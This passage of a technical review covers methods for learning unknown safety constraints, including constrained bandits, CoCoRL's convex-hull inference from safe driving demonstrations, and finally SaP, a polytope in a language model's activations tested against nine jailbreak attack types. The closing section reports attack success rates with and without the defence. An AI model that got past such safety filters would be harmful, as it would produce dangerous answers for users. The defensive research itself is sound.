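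In tests with 100 arms, BESIDE needed about half as many queries as a method that first learned which arms were safe and then compared their rewards. Camilleri and colleagues also used a heuristic based on BESIDE to train classifiers on census records. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, while limiting the share of positive predictions that were wrong. The heuristic needed about half as many labels as random selection to reach a given error share. This saving was on real data, though the labels came from existing records rather than people's judgements of behaviour.

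Das and Basu (2024), in *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, also learn the reward and several linear constraints, but recommend a mixture of arms instead of a single one. Mixtures matter when the best way to meet a limit is to choose at random, as in the delivery van example. Mixtures also make the answer very sensitive to errors. In an example with three arms, changing one constraint by 0.005 shifts the best mixture and raises the number of samples needed to the order of 40,000. Das and Basu therefore accept any permitted mixture whose reward is close enough to the best.

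They prove that one of their two methods, LAGEX, needs no more queries than the best possible method with known constraints, in the limit as the permitted chance of error goes to zero. In one of their synthetic tests, however, having to learn the constraints still took noticeably more queries than knowing them. LAGEX needed the fewest queries of the methods that had to learn the constraints, both in that test and in one with film ratings. The other method, LATS, did no better than uniform querying on the films. Unlike ACOL, both methods treat the arms as unrelated, so they would not use an answer about one controller to evaluate a similar one.

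*Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025) addresses a different source of waste by letting the learner test an arm's reward and each of its limits separately. Many methods measure all of them at once, even when only one is in doubt. A manufacturer with separate tests for comfort and safety would face this problem, but ACOL does not, because it already knows the reward and has only one limit to learn.

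All the guarantees so far fix the chance of error and let the number of queries vary. A study with paid participants often has a budget for a fixed number of answers instead. Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, give a method for this case when the reward and one cost are both unknown. They prove that its chance of error falls exponentially as the number of answers grows, at the fastest rate any method can achieve. Lindner and colleagues had suggested that G-ACOL could also stop at any time and return the best arm known to be permitted, but they gave no such guarantee.

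Bian and Tan tested their method on random problems and on film ratings. In the film test, the method had to find the film that users rated highest among those below a given score on another site. With 5,000 queries, it found the right film more often than two other methods did. The proof applies as the number of queries grows without limit, so a manufacturer cannot use it to work out how likely a mistake is after 1,000 answers.

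## Inferring limits from safe behaviour when the goals are unknown

CoCoRL learns limits from recordings of ordinary careful driving, which are often easier to collect than the answers ACOL needs. It assumes that all the drivers respected the same limits, but does not work out what each of them wanted.

### From demonstrations to constraints

CoCoRL has three steps:

1. Calculate each demonstrator's feature expectations, which gives one point per demonstrator.
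2. Take the convex hull of these points, meaning all their weighted averages. This is the estimated safe set.
3. Turn each face of the hull into a constraint, and use a standard algorithm for constrained problems to find the policy inside the hull that earns the most of any new reward.

The proof that every policy in the hull is safe takes two lines. If the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, then for every true cost

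$$\phi_j^{\top}\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)\le\sum_i w_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j .$$

Costs are linear in the features, so an average of permitted points is also permitted. This holds for any number of limits and any thresholds, even if the demonstrators are bad at their tasks, as long as they are safe.

Suppose $x$ measures how much a driver speeds and $y$ how much the driver tailgates. One driver does neither, at (0, 0). Another only speeds, at (4, 0), and a third only tailgates, at (0, 2). The hull is a triangle, and its sloping side gives the constraint $x+2y\le 4$. CoCoRL accepts a policy at (2, 1), halfway between the speeder and the tailgater. It rejects one at (3, 1), where $x+2y$ is 5. If the true limits are $x\le 4$ and $y\le 2$, this rejection is a mistake, which CoCoRL can correct only after another demonstration. A demonstration at (4, 2) would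 expand the hull to a rectangle that matches the true limits.

No method could safely have accepted (3, 1) earlier, because the real limit might have been $x+2y\le 4$. More generally, Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, there are possible limits that every demonstrator respects but the policy breaks.

CoCoRL also does not account for which direction is harmful. If the only demonstrations were at (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2), it would reject faultless driving at (0, 0), because no average of the three points equals (0, 0). A designer who knows that faultless driving is safe would have to add that point by hand.

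Demonstrators who choose the best policy their limits permit also reveal that some other policies are forbidden. If (4, 2) was the best permitted choice for a driver with a linear reward who was not indifferent among the four demonstrated points, then (5, 3) would have been better, so it must be forbidden. Whether (5, 1) is permitted remains unknown. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a future version of CoCoRL could ask people about such cases.

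### How many demonstrations it takes

A small hull is safe but may exclude the best safe policy, so Lindner and colleagues study how quickly this loss disappears. They assume that rewards are linear in the features and that new goals come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' goals.

If every demonstrator behaves optimally, the argument is about corners. A linear reward always has a best point at a corner of the true safe set. Corners that suit many goals soon appear among the demonstrations, and corners that suit few goals are rarely needed. If there are $N$ corners, the hull contains the best policy for a new goal with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

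$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}$$

demonstrations. For the rectangle's four corners and a 5% chance of error, that is 349. The number of corners can grow very fast, however. With ten features, 20 limits can produce about 4,000 corners, and 40 limits can produce about 370,000.

People rarely behave optimally, so Lindner and colleagues also consider Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who can choose any safe policy but favour those with higher reward. The probability density of a policy is proportional to $e^{\beta G}$, where $G$ is its total reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently the demonstrator prefers better policies. The bound is the same except that $e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}$ replaces $\delta/N$ in the denominator, where $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For the rectangle, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound requires more than two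 billion demonstrations.

The proof of this bound has a gap. It shows that the density at each corner is at least $e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}$, then uses this number as the probability that a demonstrator lands exactly on the corner. With a continuous range of policies, that probability is zero, so the hull stops slightly short of the corners after any finite number of demonstrations. The weaker conclusion, that the average loss shrinks towards zero, still looks right, because some demonstrators eventually land as close to each corner as one likes.

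There is another error in the result about estimated feature expectations. A designer usually has to estimate these by averaging over recorded trips, so the hull may be slightly wrong. To keep every cost within $\epsilon$ of its limit with probability $1-\delta$, given $n$ limits and $k$ demonstrators, the paper asks for more than

$$\frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

trips per demonstrator. The proof relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray, given how much each trip can change it. The inequality uses the sum of the squares of these changes, but the proof uses a single change without squaring it. A trip's total cost is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the correct calculation gives

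$$\frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The published number is too small whenever $d$ is less than $1/(1-\gamma)$. For 200 drivers, four limits, four features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, the correction raises the requirement from about 770 trips per driver to about 1,940. Neither mistake affects the basic safety proof, which assumes exact feature expectations.

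A designer who cannot tolerate exceeding the limits at all can draw a region of uncertainty around each point and keep only the policies that lie in the hull wherever the true points are within those regions. With few trips per driver, this may leave no policies.

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that the Boltzmann model, which treats people as rational apart from random noise, is too simple. They want models that allow for differences between people and situations, and for changes over time. Such differences affect CoCoRL. If all drivers leave more room than the limit requires, more recordings will not move the hull out to the limit, and the car will be safe but overcautious. If drivers disagree about the limits, the hull includes the behaviour of the most permissive ones.

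### Tests in gridworlds and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10×10 gridworlds with 20 goal squares and ten squares with limits on how often the system could visit them. They ran each of these tests with 100 random seeds. They also ran tests with only five seeds in a driving simulator, at a four-way intersection where cars could turn left, turn right or go straight. Programs rather than people produced all the demonstrations, by optimising different rewards under shared limits.

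In both settings, the researchers tested the learned limits on the original kind of task, on a new task and in a changed environment. In the gridworld, the new task had different goal squares, and the changed environment no longer had random moves. At the intersection, the new task was to drive straight using limits CoCoRL had learned from left and right turns, and the changed environment had aggressive drivers instead of the defensive ones present during learning.

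The researchers compared CoCoRL with three forms of IRL. One averaged the rewards inferred from the individual demonstrators, another inferred a shared penalty alongside separate rewards, and the third inferred a shared penalty using the true rewards. They also compared it with an idealised imitator, which had exact copies of the demonstrators' policies and picked the best one for each new goal.

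| | Same task and environment | New task | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoRL, gridworld | Safe, approaches the best return | Safe, approaches the best return | Safe, approaches the best return |
| Imitation, gridworld | Same as CoCoRL | Same as CoCoRL | Unsafe |
| CoCoRL, driving | Safe, good returns from about 200 demonstrations | Safe, good returns | Safe, good returns |
| Imitation, driving | Better than CoCoRL | Much worse than CoCoRL | Unsafe |

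The IRL methods often broke the limits in both settings. At the intersection, IRL usually avoided crashes because crashes also reduced its reward, but it broke speed limits and failed to keep safe distances when these conflicted with the goal. IRL did slightly better in the original gridworld task, reported in an appendix, where two of the three methods became safe with enough demonstrations but earned less reward than CoCoRL.

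Imitation did better than CoCoRL on the original driving task because it had perfect copies of good policies, whereas CoCoRL had to search for one. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the researchers used a fallback controller that stopped the car before the intersection and earned no reward. Part of CoCoRL's safety record therefore comes from these stops. Whenever the search did find a policy inside the hull, that policy respected the true limits.

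CoCoRL's success at going straight depended on the choice of features. The simulator measured nine, including which way the car went, but the researchers gave CoCoRL only the four that measured harm: speeding, getting too close, colliding and leaving the road. With all nine, the hull would have excluded going straight, because no average of left and right turns includes driving straight. Lindner and colleagues note that using every feature requires more varied demonstrations.

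By choosing features, the designer therefore specifies what CoCoRL should ignore. With too many features, CoCoRL forbids harmless behaviour because it is new, and it cannot learn a limit on a harmful feature that the designer left out.

The guarantee also fails if even one demonstration is unsafe. In the earlier example, a single recording at (8, 0) would lead CoCoRL to accept (6, 0), although the true limit on $x$ is 4. CoCoRL cannot detect that such a recording is a mistake.

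Even with perfect data, the limits apply only on average, as in any CMDP, so a single trip can exceed them. In the driving tests, the limits allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps, far more than most passengers would consider safe.

### What a known goal adds

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) worked on shared limits at the same time in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, but assumed the learner knows each demonstrator's reward. Knowing the reward helps because an expert who passes up a more rewarding option may be respecting a limit. Their method repeatedly looks for a constraint that the learner's policies break more than the experts do, then retrains the policies to respect it.

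One task is rarely enough to infer the limits, because the learner may forbid everything the expert happened not to do. Kim and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through for a penalty. Their method learned false walls when it was trained on one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. When trained on all ten, it approximately recovered the real maze, and its policies matched the experts' reward and safety.

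Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but object that it replays what experts have already done, and so may perform very badly on a new task. The objection holds when the features record every situation and action, as in the gridworlds, where CoCoRL did no better than imitation until the environment changed. It applies less when there are a few well-chosen features, since CoCoRL learned to drive straight after seeing only turns. Kim and colleagues can generalise further because they assume that the true constraint belongs to a known set of candidates. But their guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it bounds violations on average across tasks, while CoCoRL's covers every policy in the hull.

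They also avoid the impossibility result about shared penalties by scaling the penalty separately for each task. In the delivery van example, a penalty of 1 on the second street makes both demonstrators' behaviour optimal if its weight is 0 for the first demonstrator and 1 for the second. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies their method to safety filters, which override any controller action that would lead to danger.

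Methods that learn from known rewards often have to try out policies during training, some of which may be unsafe. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by learning a model of the system's movements from safe demonstrations. They use the model to simulate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treat it as evidence of what is forbidden. The learned limits apply at every step rather than on average, and in simulated robot tasks they led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. But the method relies on experts being close to optimal, because it cannot distinguish an expert who overlooks a better option from one who avoids it for safety.

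*Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that estimates how closely a situation resembles the demonstrations and discourages high reward predictions in unfamiliar ones. It doesn't build an explicit set of constraints. It requires a known task reward and learns partly by trial and error.

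Papadopoulos and Vouros used demonstrations from people, who controlled simulated robots with a keyboard and provided 40 safe examples for each of four tasks. SafeQIL reduced safety costs by 30% to 92% compared with a system trained without constraints. However, its average costs still ranged from 29 to 70, while the human demonstrators had none, and its average reward was negative on two tasks. An earlier method, VICRL, had lower costs than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but much lower reward on two of those three. Papadopoulos and Vouros did not test CoCoRL, so these results do not show how it would perform with human data.

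### A polytope inside a language model

Xin Chen and Andreas Krause, who co-wrote the CoCoRL paper, later applied its geometry to language models. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces SaP, short for Safety Polytope. A polytope is a region with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as CoCoRL's hull. SaP places one in the space of a model's activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

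Calculating a convex hull in so many dimensions is impractical. Chen and colleagues instead train the polytope on examples labelled safe or unsafe, so that safe examples fall inside every face and each unsafe example falls outside at least one. A small network first converts the activations into features that are easier to separate. SaP checks the activations before the model generates each word or word fragment. If they are outside the polytope, SaP changes them as little as it can to bring them back in. The model's weights stay the same.

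The researchers tested SaP against nine kinds of attack that use specially written prompts to get harmful answers. They trained it on examples from the three most effective attacks on each model.

| Model | Successful attacks without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, hardly changed. An ordinary neural network of the same size was better at telling safe from unsafe text, but it was a worse defence when used to steer the models. Some faces of the polytope specialised in particular harms, such as kidnapping or bullying, although the training texts were labelled only as safe or unsafe. However, SaP often made Ministral's answers incoherent under attack, so some of its success may come from answers being useless rather than safe.

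CoCoRL's safety proof does not apply to SaP. In CoCoRL, a point halfway between two demonstrators has the same average costs as following each of them half the time. A point halfway between two sets of activations has no such meaning, and the text it produces could be harmful even if both originals were harmless. SaP's polytope can also include regions with no training examples, which CoCoRL would exclude. CoCoRL's convergence results don't apply either, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous theory. Unlike CoCoRL, SaP also needs unsafe examples.

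Chen and colleagues found that 20 to 30 faces were usually enough for a good defence. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate polytope for each of 14 categories of harm. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, with only a few active at once. On a model with 9 billion parameters, two faces worked best for 12 categories, with accuracy of roughly 95% to 99%. That still makes about 28 faces in total, similar to the number in a single SaP polytope. On a smaller model, using two faces reduced accuracy for the child abuse category from 93% to 83%. Uehara and colleagues tested only whether the polytopes could classify text similar to their training data, not whether they could withstand attacks.
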